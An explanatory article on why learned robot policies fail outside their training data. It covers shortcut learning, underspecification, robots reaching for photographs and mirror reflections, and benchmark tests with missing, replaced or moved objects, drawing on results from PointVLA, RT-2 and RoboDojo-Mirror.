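# Why a robot that succeeds on real objects may fail on pictures of them: out-of-distribution brittleness in learned policies

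## What does a learned policy learn, and what does training leave undecided?

A learned robot policy is a function that turns what a robot observes, mainly camera images, into its next movement. Engineers fit this function to examples of a task, or to a score for doing the task well, rather than writing it by hand. Such policies can fold laundry, assemble boxes and tidy kitchens, but many fail when a scene differs from the training data in a way a person would hardly notice. Researchers call such a scene out-of-distribution, and the tendency to fail there brittleness.

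In *PointVLA* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues tested policies on a two-armed robot that picks up bottles of laundry detergent from a conveyor belt and packs them into a box. When they replaced the bottle on the belt with a screen showing a photograph of it, the robot reached for the photograph under several of the policies. Its motors and cameras worked as before, and it packed real bottles with some success. What can a policy have learned from real bottles if it treats an image of one in the same way?

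Robots also fail when a task is about the picture itself and the policy doesn't recognise what the picture shows. For example, a policy told to put a can next to the photograph of a certain singer may not recognise the singer. This failure can have different causes from acting on a picture as if it were the object, so evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

### Kinds of policy

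*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) represents a policy as π(A | o), a probability distribution over movements A given an observation o. The observation consists of images from one or more cameras, the robot's joint angles and gripper opening, and usually a written instruction. The policy normally outputs a short sequence of movements, which the robot carries out before querying the policy again.

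In imitation learning, people perform the task, mostly by steering the robot remotely. Each recording, or demonstration, pairs the robot's observation at each moment with the movement the person chose. Training adjusts the policy's parameters until its movements match the recorded ones. In one common form, it minimises the sum of −log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) over all recorded pairs, which makes the recorded movements as probable as possible under the policy.

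Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a reward, a number that scores how well an attempt went. The robot tries different actions, and training makes those that led to high reward more likely. The two methods can be combined. A procedure called RECAP, for example, trains a policy on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and an expert's corrections.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is first trained on images and text from the web. Engineers then train it on robot data to output movements, hoping that what it learned about words and objects carries over to the robot. Google's RT-2 introduced the term in 2023. Many experiments in this field use the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, the last two from the company Physical Intelligence.

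A world-action model learns to predict future images as well as actions, and most start from a model that generates video. *Fast-WAM* (2026) distinguishes two main designs. Some models generate the future images first and derive the action from them, while others model images and actions in one shared process. A trained model may not have to predict images when it runs. For example, GR-1, an early world-action model described in *Physical AI* (2026), learns by predicting images and actions jointly but only has to predict actions in use.

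Not every robot uses this sort of policy. Kadam and Parsa mention two Gemini 4 models that control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. Google introduced the models in October and November 2026.

### Why training settles only the cases it contains

Training ranks policies by their total error on the recorded cases. If two policies produce identical movements for every observation of the kind recorded and differ on all others, their errors are equal and the training score gives no reason to prefer either. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the two policies agree on those as well. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because the robot receives reward only in the situations it encounters.

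The usual safeguard is to test the policy on a random part of the data held out from training. This catches a policy that has only memorised its examples, but it misses a wrong rule that happens to hold throughout the data, because the test cases come from the same source as the training cases.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, since the network could go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, the moons being smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and location.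 It had learned to go by location, and nothing in the training data showed that shape was the intended rule.

Which of the rules that fit the training data a network learns depends partly on its design and partly on something close to chance. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have learned the rule based on location. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They retrained models while varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting state. Scores on held-out data stayed about the same, but scores varied more on stress tests, which probe one specific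 behaviour with specially designed inputs. Their cases came from image recognition, medicine and language and included no robots, but the argument does not depend on the kind of output a model produces. Two robots with the same data, code and test score could well behave differently when shown a photograph.

### The apple that never changes

A person might record 1,000 demonstrations of steering a robot arm to pick up an apple. In every one, the apple is red, round and solid, and it lies on the same spot on the table. At least four rules would send the arm to the right point in all 1,000 recordings: reach for the red thing, reach for the round thing, reach for that spot, and reach for the apple. The 1,000 recordings provide no more evidence for choosing among these rules than a single recording would.

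To tell them apart, someone has to build scenes in which the features come apart.

| Test scene | What it removes | "The red thing" | "The round thing" | "That place" | "The apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the apple on the usual spot | Solidity | Reaches | Reaches | Reaches | Does not reach |
| Red block on the usual spot | Round shape | Reaches | Does not reach | Reaches | Does not reach |
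| Real apple on a new spot | Usual place | Reaches for the apple | Reaches for the apple | Reaches for the empty spot | Reaches for the apple |

The three rows together distinguish all four rules, because no two rule columns are the same. No single row is enough to do this; for example, a policy that reaches for the photograph may be following colour, outline or place.

A rule can also combine features. "Reach for whatever is red and round" predicts the same behavior as "reach for whatever is round" in every row, but a test with a green apple would distinguish them. Four features (red, round, solid, in that place) make 15 combinations, and a policy might require any one of them. Removing one feature at a time identifies the combination in four tests, provided each feature is either strictly necessary or irrelevant to the policy. Real networks tend to weigh cues against each other, so results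 are rates that have to be measured over repeated trials.

A test scene should also change only the feature it targets. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) organises robot testing around this idea. It starts from a base task such as "put carrot on plate", makes one change, and classifies the change by what it affects: the images, the instruction, or the movement an expert would make. In a task with an apple, making the apple green changes only the images, while moving it also changes the correct movement.

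The photograph is an unusual case in this taxonomy. Replacing an object with its photograph leaves nothing to grasp, so the correct movement changes completely, but the image hardly changes if the camera is in the right position. The most similar cases are hidden changes, such as a different weight or a more slippery surface.

### Distribution shift, proxies and shortcuts

A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training cases and the process that produces the cases a policy handles later. Some shifts do much more harm than others. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a mobile robot on picking up objects from a cabinet top, changing one condition at a time. Its policy had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 91.7% of trials with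 nothing changed, 88.9% with a new background, 83.3% with new lighting, 80.6% with unfamiliar objects nearby, 52.8% with a new table texture, and 45.8% with a new camera angle.

Those figures rest on a dozen trials per variation, so the small differences mean little. The large ones fit the argument above. The demonstrations contained many backgrounds, so the policy had to learn to cope with them. But the robot's head had the same orientation in every demonstration, so training never tested what the policy would do from another angle.

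A proxy is a feature or goal that coincided with the intended one during training but may not later. In the example above, redness and the spot on the table are both proxies for being an apple. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a proxy, so it works in training but not in general. It does no visible harm until a shift exposes it. For example, a robot that identifies apples by redness works well as long as every apple is red.

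D'Amour and colleagues separate two ways in which proxies cause trouble. Sometimes the proxy carries information that the intended features lack, so the best-scoring rule has to use it. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In other cases the intended rule would score just as well, but nothing in training favors it over the proxy. The apple is an example of this second kind, and the detergent bottle probably is too. This is mildly encouraging, because in such cases a policy could stop relying on the proxy without getting worse at its original task.

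*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines shortcut learning formally for robots. It divides the factors that shape an observation into task-relevant factors u, such as the object's position and the instruction, and irrelevant factors v, such as the camera's viewpoint. The correct action depends only on u. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions also depend on v, which can happen when u and v are not independent in the training data.

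They also calculate the strength of the link between task and viewpoint in a dataset made of two equally large batches that share no tasks or viewpoints, where task and viewpoint vary independently within each batch. Measured as normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1, the link equals 4 ÷ (C + 4), where C is the variety of tasks plus the variety of viewpoints within each batch, in bits, summed over both batches. If each batch has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint alone determines the task. If each batch has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the link drops to one third.

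Xing and colleagues then produced the extreme case on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on two batches of demonstrations, each pairing one camera viewpoint with one object and its instruction, then tested it with the pairings swapped. The robot often ignored the instruction and carried out the task that belonged to the viewpoint. Its success rate was 0.2, and human judges gave it a score of 0.6 for following the shortcut, where 0 means no shortcut. When the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints, the shortcut score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 0.75. The new demonstrations included neither of the swapped pairings, but they were enough to make the viewpoint an unreliable guide to the task.

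π0 was no blank slate in this experiment, and that bears on a natural objection. A VLA begins with a great deal of knowledge about what words and objects look like, so one might expect it to settle on the intended rule without being shown every contrast. Evidently this knowledge does not guarantee it. In the case of photographs there is a further reason for doubt: every apple in a collection of web images is already a picture of an apple, and a model that answers "apple" to a photograph of one is answering correctly. Web pretraining gives such a model little cause to separate objects from pictures of them.

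Calling a rule a shortcut doesn't specify what kind of mistake the robot makes when the rule fails. The robot might mistake the photograph for a bottle, or its failure might be goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues an unintended goal.

### What one camera image leaves out

A photograph removes an object's solidity, which is also the feature that a single camera image records worst. A point X metres to the side and Z metres away appears f × X ÷ Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels, so doubling both X and Z leaves its position unchanged. At a focal length of 600 pixels, an apple 8 cm wide at a distance of 1 m spans 48 pixels, and so does a 16 cm wide apple in a picture 2 m away. A good enough flat picture can therefore reproduce the image of a solid object from one fixed viewpoint.

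A second viewpoint brings the distance back. When a camera shifts sideways, near points move further across the image than distant ones, and the size of this movement is the disparity:

disparity = focal length × camera shift ÷ distance

*Depth Map from Stereo Images*, a tutorial for the OpenCV vision library, gives this formula for two cameras side by side. It also holds for one camera that slides sideways past a still scene. The example here uses a focal length of 600 pixels and a shift of 5 cm, which are realistic values. Sample code in *The basics of stereo depth vision*, by the depth-camera maker RealSense, has a focal length of 942.8 and cameras 54.8 mm apart.

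If an overhead camera is 1.0 m from the belt and 0.9 m from the top of the bottle, a point on the belt moves 30 pixels and a point on top of the bottle moves 33. A camera on the robot's wrist is much closer, perhaps 0.3 m from the belt and 0.2 m from the top of the bottle, so the same points move 100 and 150 pixels. All points of a flat picture that faces the camera are at the same distance, so they all move by the same amount. The difference between bottle and picture is therefore about 3 pixels from overhead and 50 from the wrist.

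A three-pixel difference is small, and policies often work on small images, which makes it smaller. Shrinking an image from 640 to 320 pixels wide, for example, reduces the difference to less than 2 pixels.

Even the large difference at the wrist helps only a policy that compares views. Most VLAs receive images from the current time step alone, as Kadam and Parsa point out, so they cannot compare wrist-camera images from before and after the camera moves. Several cameras can supply more than one view at once, but often from very different angles, and the policy would have to learn how the views correspond. Ordinary demonstrations don't require it to learn this, because everything in them that looked like a bottle was a bottle, so a rule that ignores depth fits them as well as one that computes it.

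Li and colleagues found the same neglect of depth in another test, which didn't involve a picture. They trained a robot to pick up a piece of bread that lay on a 3 mm sheet of foam in every demonstration, then replaced the foam with a 52 mm layer. The images from the cameras on the robot's wrists contained evidence of the change, because an object 30 cm away looks about a fifth larger when it is raised 5 cm towards the camera. All four policies that used ordinary camera images, including OpenVLA, located the bread, pushed down on it and tried to close the gripper at the old height.

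## What do robots do when they see a picture or reflection of an object?

### A photograph on the conveyor belt

When Li and colleagues showed their robot a photograph of a detergent bottle on a screen, the correct response was to do nothing. The two-armed robot had one camera above the conveyor belt and one on each wrist. Its normal five-step task was to straighten a box, pack two bottles one after the other, and close the box's two flaps. Anyone standing next to the belt could tell the bottle on the screen from a real one, but the two looked very similar in the overhead camera's image.

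Five policies had three trials each. OpenVLA and DexVLA, both VLAs, tried to grasp the bottle on the screen. Diffusion Policy, an older kind of policy with no pretrained language model, and ScaleDP-1B, a billion-parameter version of it, also failed every trial. Only PointVLA passed, which adds a depth camera's measurements of the scene's 3D shape to DexVLA.

| Policy | Steps completed with real bottles (out of 5, average of 11 runs) | Photograph trials passed | Raised-bread trials passed |
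|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.36 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.36 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| ScaleDP-1B | 0.72 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| DexVLA | 1.72 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| PointVLA | 2.36 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

With so few trials, the photograph result is little more than a demonstration. A policy that avoided the photograph half the time would still fail three trials in a row one time in eight. OpenVLA's failures are especially weak evidence, since it completed no steps in 8 of its 11 runs with real bottles. The comparison between DexVLA and PointVLA is more informative, because PointVLA builds on DexVLA, and DexVLA completed at least one step in 9 of 11 runs. But Li and colleagues also invented PointVLA and chose a test that suits a policy with a depth sensor.

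DexVLA repeatedly tried to pick up the bottle on the screen. Li and colleagues explain this by saying that the model "believes the object is present" but keeps failing to grasp it. However, a policy can repeat itself without holding a belief. If it receives only the current images, its input after a failed grasp is almost the same as before, so it outputs almost the same movement. Trying again would be right if a real bottle had slipped out of the gripper. But DexVLA kept trying even though each attempt brought a wrist camera close to the screen, where a flat picture differs most from a solid bottle.

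Testing DexVLA with an empty belt would have made the result easier to interpret. The demonstrations taught the robot to reach for bottles on the belt, so it might have reached for the same spot with no bottle or picture there. Testing PointVLA with a real bottle standing on the screen would also have helped. PointVLA had presumably never received depth measurements of a screen in training, so it might have stayed still because the input was unfamiliar rather than because it detected that the bottle was missing.

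In the test with the raised bread, PointVLA had to close its gripper higher than in its demonstrations, and it picked up the bread in all five trials. This makes it less likely that unfamiliar depth measurements simply stop the policy. The test used a different robot and separately trained policies, so it doesn't directly explain what happened at the conveyor belt, but it does show that PointVLA can use depth measurements to correct a movement.

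### When the picture is the right target

In other tasks the robot should go to the picture, and it fails if it doesn't recognise what the picture shows. The best-known example is the instruction to move a can of Coke to Taylor Swift, which requires the robot to find her photograph on the table. *RT-2* (2023), which introduced Google's VLA of that name, tested this instruction and two others that named Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg. The robot demonstrations contained nothing like this, so the task measured whether the model could apply knowledge from the web.

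The researchers ran each instruction five times. The larger of two RT-2 versions succeeded in 8 of 15 trials (53%), and the smaller one in 33%. RT-1 and VC-1, two policies that did not start from an image-and-text model, each succeeded in 20%. OpenVLA later attempted the Taylor Swift instruction with photographs of three celebrities on the table and succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. In the same comparison, RT-2-X, a successor to RT-2, succeeded in 3 of 5, RT-1-X in 2, and the policy Octo in none.

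Most of these scores are hard to tell apart from guessing. A policy that always carried the can to one of three photographs at random would succeed a third of the time. If the original scenes also contained three photographs, such a policy would score 8 of 15 or better in about 9% of experiments. The evidence is stronger when it includes three similar instructions that described people by appearance, such as "move coke can to person with glasses". Across all six instructions, the larger RT-2 succeeded in 16 of 30 trials. Guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. So in 2023 a robot policy could sometimes recognise a person in a photograph and act accordingly, though far from reliably.

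Success at this task doesn't show that a policy can tell a picture from a real object or person. The scene contained a photograph of Taylor Swift but not Swift herself, so a policy would have moved the can to the same place whether it treated the photograph as a picture or as a person. A better test would use a can, a real apple and a photograph of an apple. "Put the can next to the apple" and "put the can next to the photograph of the apple" call for different movements, so a policy that always went to whatever looked most like an apple would get one of them wrong.

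*RT-2* came close to such a test with the instruction "move apple to apple". The other instructions in the same group were to move the apple to a tree, a duck and a matching card, which suggests that the destinations were pictures. If so, the robot had to take the real apple to the pictured one, and would have failed if it tried to grasp the picture. The larger RT-2 succeeded in 60% of trials with this group of instructions, and the smaller one in 20%, the same as RT-1. The paper gives no separate score for the apple, and even a good score would not show which cue the robot used to tell the two apples apart, since a card lying flat on a table also differs from an apple in outline and size.

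### Copies in a mirror

A robot may see an object and its mirror reflection at the same time, so it has to act on the right one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, measured how mirrors affect five policies in simulation. Their benchmark, RoboDojo-Mirror, uses eight tasks from the existing RoboDojo test suite, including stacking blocks, folding clothes, inserting tubes and covering blocks with cups.

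Each task has four versions: the original scene, one with an upright mirror near the edge of the table, one with two upright mirrors at right angles, and one in which the tabletop is a mirror. The instructions, starting positions and success criteria stay the same. None of the policies received extra training with mirrors.

WALL-OSS is a vision-language-action model, while VPP2 and Awomo-0.5 are world-action models. Rex-M1 Preview is another pretrained robot policy. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, controlled the robot by specifying where each hand should go and how far its gripper should open. Astra had 40 trials per version, and the other policies had 120.

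| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 46.9 (38.3 to 55.3) |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 40.6 (34.2 to 46.9) |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 50.0 (42.2 to 58.1) |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 56.7 (48.3 to 65.0) |
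| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.8 (1.7 to 20.0) |

Every policy did worse with every arrangement of mirrors, but the effect varied widely between tasks. WALL-OSS covered the blocks with cups in every trial without a mirror and in no trial with one. Its success rate at folding clothes fell much less, from 87% to between 60% and 73%.

Astra's average drop in success rate was about a quarter of the next smallest, although it started from a similar rate. It touched the upright mirrors more often than any other policy, in 55% of trials with one mirror and 85% with two, but still completed many of the tasks, possibly because it received feedback after each movement and kept a history of the whole trial, so it could change course after bumping into the glass. Its general knowledge of mirrors may also have helped. The benchmark doesn't test these explanations separately. Liu and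 colleagues also warn against ranking the policies by these results, because the policies had different limits on how long they could act.

### How much of the harm comes from reflections?

A robot might fail near an upright mirror for reasons that have little to do with reflections. It might hit the glass, or any large new object near its workspace might disrupt it. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 trials with matte panels of the same size in the same positions.

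Some trials succeeded both in the original scene and with matte panels but failed with mirrors. In 50% to 88% of these cases, depending on the policy and the number of mirrors, the robot never touched the mirrors or the panels, so collisions can't explain all of these failures.

The trial counts also give the robots' success rates with matte panels, and by this measure the reflections look less important. With one mirror, WALL-OSS succeeded in 26 of 120 trials. Nine trials failed only with the mirror and four failed only with the panel, so it must have succeeded in 26 + 9 − 4 = 31 trials with the panel. The same calculation gives the other rates for matte panels.

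| Policy and arrangement | Original scene | Matte panels | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

A single matte panel caused most of the drop in performance that a single mirror did. The reflective surface lowered performance by only another 4 points for WALL-OSS and 7.5 for Awomo-0.5, and differences of this size could be due to chance. With two mirrors, the reflections lowered performance by 19 points for WALL-OSS and more than 32 for Awomo-0.5. Failures that occurred only with mirrors outnumbered those that occurred only with panels by 25 to 2 for WALL-OSS and by 42 to 3 for Awomo-0.5. The effect may be larger with two mirrors because, at right angles, they can show three images of each object, whereas a single mirror shows one.

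The large average drops in the benchmark therefore have at least two causes. A new object near the workspace causes many failures by itself, and reflections cause more, at least when there are several of them. Liu and colleagues did not run panel trials with the other three policies, so the two causes could contribute in different proportions to those policies' drops.

The largest drop in the benchmark came on a mirrored tabletop, where Rex-M1 Preview's score fell from 66.7% to 4.2%. The mirrored tabletop had the same size and position as the ordinary one, so it added no obstacle. The reflections may not have caused all of the drop, because the surface was also unfamiliar, and a new table texture alone greatly reduced performance in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. The benchmark has no trials on an unfamiliar tabletop without reflections, so we can't tell how much of the drop the reflections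 caused.

### Reaching for the reflection or missing the object

Liu and colleagues call it phantom targeting when a robot directs its movements at an object's reflection instead of the physical object. They distinguish this from spatial mislocalisation, in which the robot acts in the wrong place relative to the real object but shows no clear sign of aiming at the reflection. In that case, the robot may have the right target but misjudge where it is.

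With an upright mirror, the position of the hand could in principle show whether the robot reached for the reflection or misjudged where the block was. A reflection appears as far behind the mirror as the object is in front of it, so the reflection of a block 20 cm from the mirror appears 40 cm from the block. A robot that reaches for the reflection ends up with its hand against the glass, while one that slightly misjudges the block's position closes its hand on air beside the block. On a mirrored tabletop the difference is harder to see, because the reflection begins directly underneath the block.

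The benchmark results don't include a count of phantom targeting, so the best evidence for it is how long the robots stayed in contact with the mirrors. Liu and colleagues selected failures that occurred only with two mirrors, and in which the robot touched the mirrors and, in the matching trial, the panels. WALL-OSS was in contact with the mirrors for 44% of the trial time, compared with 24% for the panels. For Awomo-0.5, the figures were 32% and 5%. This is what we would expect if the robots kept reaching for an object behind the glass. But the comparison covers only six pairs of trials for WALL-OSS and seven for Awomo-0.5, and a robot might press against a mirror for other reasons, such as losing track of the real object.

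Liu and colleagues added three experiments that looked at the robots' behaviour more closely.

The researchers compared ordinary and mirrored tabletops by counting trials with empty grasps, in which the gripper closed and rose without ever having the target between its fingers. VPP2 made empty grasps in none of 45 trials on the ordinary table and in 43 of 45 on the mirrored one, while its success rate fell from 97.8% to 4.4%. The increase in empty grasps was smaller for WALL-OSS (from 24% to 40% of trials) and Awomo-0.5 (from 9% to 18%). Astra succeeded in 5 of 15 trials on both tables, but its empty grasps rose from two trials to four, so behaviour can change even when the success rate does not.

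Some failures on the mirrored table did not involve empty grasps. When stacking blocks, Awomo-0.5 succeeded in ten of 15 trials on the ordinary table and none of 15 on the mirrored one, where it made no empty grasps. In 12 of the mirrored trials it closed its gripper at least once without then lifting the gripper, compared with one trial on the ordinary table. VPP2's empty grasps show only that its hand was in the wrong place. The policy may have aimed at the reflection, or the reflection may have distorted its estimate of where the real object was.

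The robot had to push a T-shaped block clear of an upright mirror. The block started out touching the mirror, so the block and its reflection looked like a single larger shape. Astra succeeded in all 15 trials, often by repositioning its hand after hitting the mirror. WALL-OSS succeeded in 18 of 45 trials and VPP2 in 8 of 45. In one arrangement, VPP2 hit the mirror about 12 times per trial and moved the block less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

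Two controls suggest that much of VPP2's difficulty came from continuing a movement that the mirror blocked, rather than from failing to tell where the block ended and its reflection began. Covering the join between the two with a matte strip did not improve its performance. Without the strip, VPP2 succeeded in 5 of 15 trials when the mirror was solid, but in all 15 when the researchers changed the simulation so that the arm could pass through it. VPP2 could therefore find the block well enough to move it.

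One experiment tested whether robots could use a reflection to find hidden objects. The robots had to cover blocks with cups while a raised panel hid both from the main camera, which could see them only in a mirror. The wrist cameras saw some of them directly. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 had completed the task in every trial in the original scene. With the objects hidden, they touched a real cup in at most 27% of trials and never completed the task. Astra touched a cup in all 15 trials but completed the task in only two.

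Adding a sentence to the instruction saying that the visible objects were images in a mirror did not consistently improve performance. Like the Taylor Swift task, this experiment requires a robot to use what an image shows, which is a different ability from ignoring a reflection. The raised panel also blocked the main camera's usual view of the objects. There were no trials that hid the objects without providing a mirror, so it is unclear whether the reflections helped, hurt or made no difference.

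### Mirrors on a real table

Liu and colleagues also tested two policies, π0.5 and the world-action model FastWAM, on a real robot arm. The arm had to put produce in a basket, stack two blocks, turn over a plastic bracket and insert a cylinder into a holder. Each policy had 40 trials in each condition.

| Policy | No mirror | Upright mirror | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
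| FastWAM | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

The effect of mirrors is therefore not just an artefact of simulated images. However, these trials had no matte panels, so much of the drop with an upright mirror may again be due to the presence of a new object.

On the mirrored tabletop, the robots may have found roughly the right place but misjudged the exact position. Both policies stacked the blocks in 80% of trials without a mirror and in none on the mirrored tabletop, while π0.5's success rate at putting the produce in the basket fell from 90% to 60%. Stacking requires more precision than dropping something into a basket, so small position errors would make it fail more often. With ten trials per task, this evidence is only suggestive, and phantom targeting could also be more common with blocks for some other reason.

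### How reflections differ from photographs

A photograph of a bottle and a reflection of one can look the same in a single image, but a policy needs different evidence to tell each from a real bottle. A policy that compares viewpoints could detect that the photographed bottle is flat. The same comparison would place the reflected bottle behind the mirror, because the reflection shifts as a real bottle there would when the camera moves. To reject the reflection, the policy would need other cues, such as the mirror's frame or the fact that the reflection always moves with the original.

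For the same reason, PointVLA's success with a photograph may not extend to mirrors. Liu and colleagues cite MIRA-Bench, a test of vision-language models on mirror scenes, in which models had difficulty reconciling reflections with depth measurements. The policies in RoboDojo-Mirror used colour images without depth, so their results don't show whether a depth sensor would have helped.

Depth that a network estimates from a colour image offers even less protection, because a reflected room looks as deep as a real one. In *Agent-Centric Relation Graph for Object Visual Navigation*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent to use such estimates as it moved through rooms to a named object, such as a television. The agent reached its target in 77.6% of trials. In one failure they describe, it found the target in a mirror and kept moving towards the glass. This is a single example,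 but it shows that an agent trained by reinforcement learning can make a navigation version of the phantom targeting mistake, so the mistake isn't limited to robot arms or to policies that imitate people.

Reflections can also show whether a robot is responding to an object's appearance or its location. The photograph on the conveyor belt could not distinguish these, because the screen lay where real bottles had lain in training. A reflection in an upright mirror appears behind the glass, where the robot has never picked anything up. If the robot consistently heads for the reflection, it must be responding to the object's appearance.

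## Is the robot following the object, its usual place, the scene or the instruction?

Researchers have run tests like those in the apple example on many policies. They remove, replace or move the object, or change the instruction, and keep everything else as it was in the demonstrations. If the robot moves as before, the policy did not depend on what they changed.

The success rate alone can't show which cue a policy follows. A robot told to pick up an apple that has been moved can fail by reaching for the apple and dropping it, or by closing its gripper where the apple used to be. The gripper's position distinguishes the two failures, so the more informative studies record where the gripper went and what it touched.

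### Removing the object

Many of these tests start from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes these tasks more than the standard test does. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still moved to where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air. They describe this result as qualitative, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

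A real robot made the same mistake in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations with a lemon, a mangosteen, a fruit basket and two other objects. They then told the robot to put all the fruit into the basket when there was no mangosteen on the table. The robot packed the lemon, then grasped at the air where the mangosteen would have been.

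These results show that a policy can start a grasp without seeing the object. They don't show what triggered the grasp instead, because the object's usual place, the rest of the scene and the instruction were all unchanged. The policy might also look for the bottle first and go to its position in the demonstrations only when it finds no bottle. Ruling this out requires a test with the bottle visible somewhere else.

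### Replacing the object with a look-alike

The same researchers built BeTTER, a simulated benchmark with ten basic tasks and 60 variations. In one task, packing fruit for lunch, they replaced a red apple with a red block in the same position. The policies they tested often grasped the block, but π0.5 rejected it in 85% of trials. Since the colour and position had not changed, π0.5 was probably using some other feature, such as shape.

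The 85% may include some trials in which the policy did not detect the difference, because a robot that stalls for an unrelated reason also leaves the block alone. π0.5 often stopped moving early in another BeTTER test.

The ability did not carry over to a cluttered desk, where the robot had to clear away rubbish such as crumpled napkins and leave useful objects such as a computer mouse. The researchers measured the distractor grasp rate, the share of grasp attempts aimed at a wrong object. In layouts new to the policies, π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5 all had substantial rates. The measure leaves out trials without a grasp attempt, so a policy whose only attempt was at a wrong object would have a rate of 100%.

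In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested five policies, including π0.5 and the world-action model DreamZero, on a wider range of scenes in simulated rooms. In clutter, the policies acted on the wrong object 30% of the time.

One of their tasks was to pick up an object with others packed around it, and each policy attempted it in 1,000 scenes. DreamZero succeeded most often, in 18.0%, and π0.5 succeeded in 14.1%. Success rates with five or more objects near the target were less than half of those with none. In 200 scenes that the researchers examined for causes of failure, almost all of the drop came from policies approaching the wrong object, rather than from clutter making the target physically harder to grasp.

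### Asking for an object that is not there

In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) put a single object on a table in front of a real robot arm and told the robot to place either that object or a different one in a bin. The four objects were ketchup, mustard, a bag of coffee and a bottle of olive oil. They tested each policy 20 times on each of the 16 combinations of requested and shown object.

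A policy that used the instruction would pick up the ketchup only when asked for it. But π0, π0.5 and the π0 variant π0-FAST often picked up the wrong object in more than 75% of trials.

A larger test ran 100 trials per policy with the requested object always missing, and counted a trial as correct only if the robot picked up nothing. π0.5 was correct in at most about 40% of trials, and π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5 in 10% to 15%. When the requested object was on the table, the policies completed the task in at least 80% of trials. Ordinary failures, which could occur in up to 20% of trials, could therefore explain every apparent refusal by the three weaker policies, though not all of π0.5's.

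The training data may explain why. Vo and colleagues recorded 2,000 demonstrations, each with a single object on the table and an instruction that named it. A policy could match every demonstration by picking up whatever was on the table, so it never had to use the name. When the researchers added up to seven other objects, the success rates of all four policies fell below 10%, compared with 12.5% for a robot choosing at random among eight objects.

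π0.5 rejected the wrong object in 85% of trials in the apple test and in at most 40% here. The two results are compatible because the researchers had fine-tuned π0.5 on different data. "π0.5" is the name of a starting point, and what a robot does with it depends heavily on the demonstrations that came afterwards.

### Moving the object

If the object is in view but in a new place, a policy that follows the object and a policy that follows the place will send the gripper to different points. But a new place may also require a movement the robot has never practised. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, avoided this problem with a simulated task that used five objects and five regions of a table. Each object appeared in three of the regions during training and in the other two during the test. The policy had therefore seen every object and practised reaching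 into every region, but not in the combinations used in the test.

They trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, and ran 100 trials with familiar pairings and 100 with the new ones.

| Pairing of object and region | Grasped the requested object | Grasped any object | Gripper ended within 5 cm of the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| New | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The last column shows that with familiar pairings, the gripper always ended near the right object. Each object had three possible regions, so a policy that ignored the camera images could not have done this. With new pairings, the gripper ended near the right object only 2% of the time. Picking a region at random would have been right about 20% of the time, so the lower rate suggests that the policy kept going to regions where the requested object had been in training. SmolVLA seems to have learned 15 combinations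 of object and place, rather than learning to find an object wherever it is.

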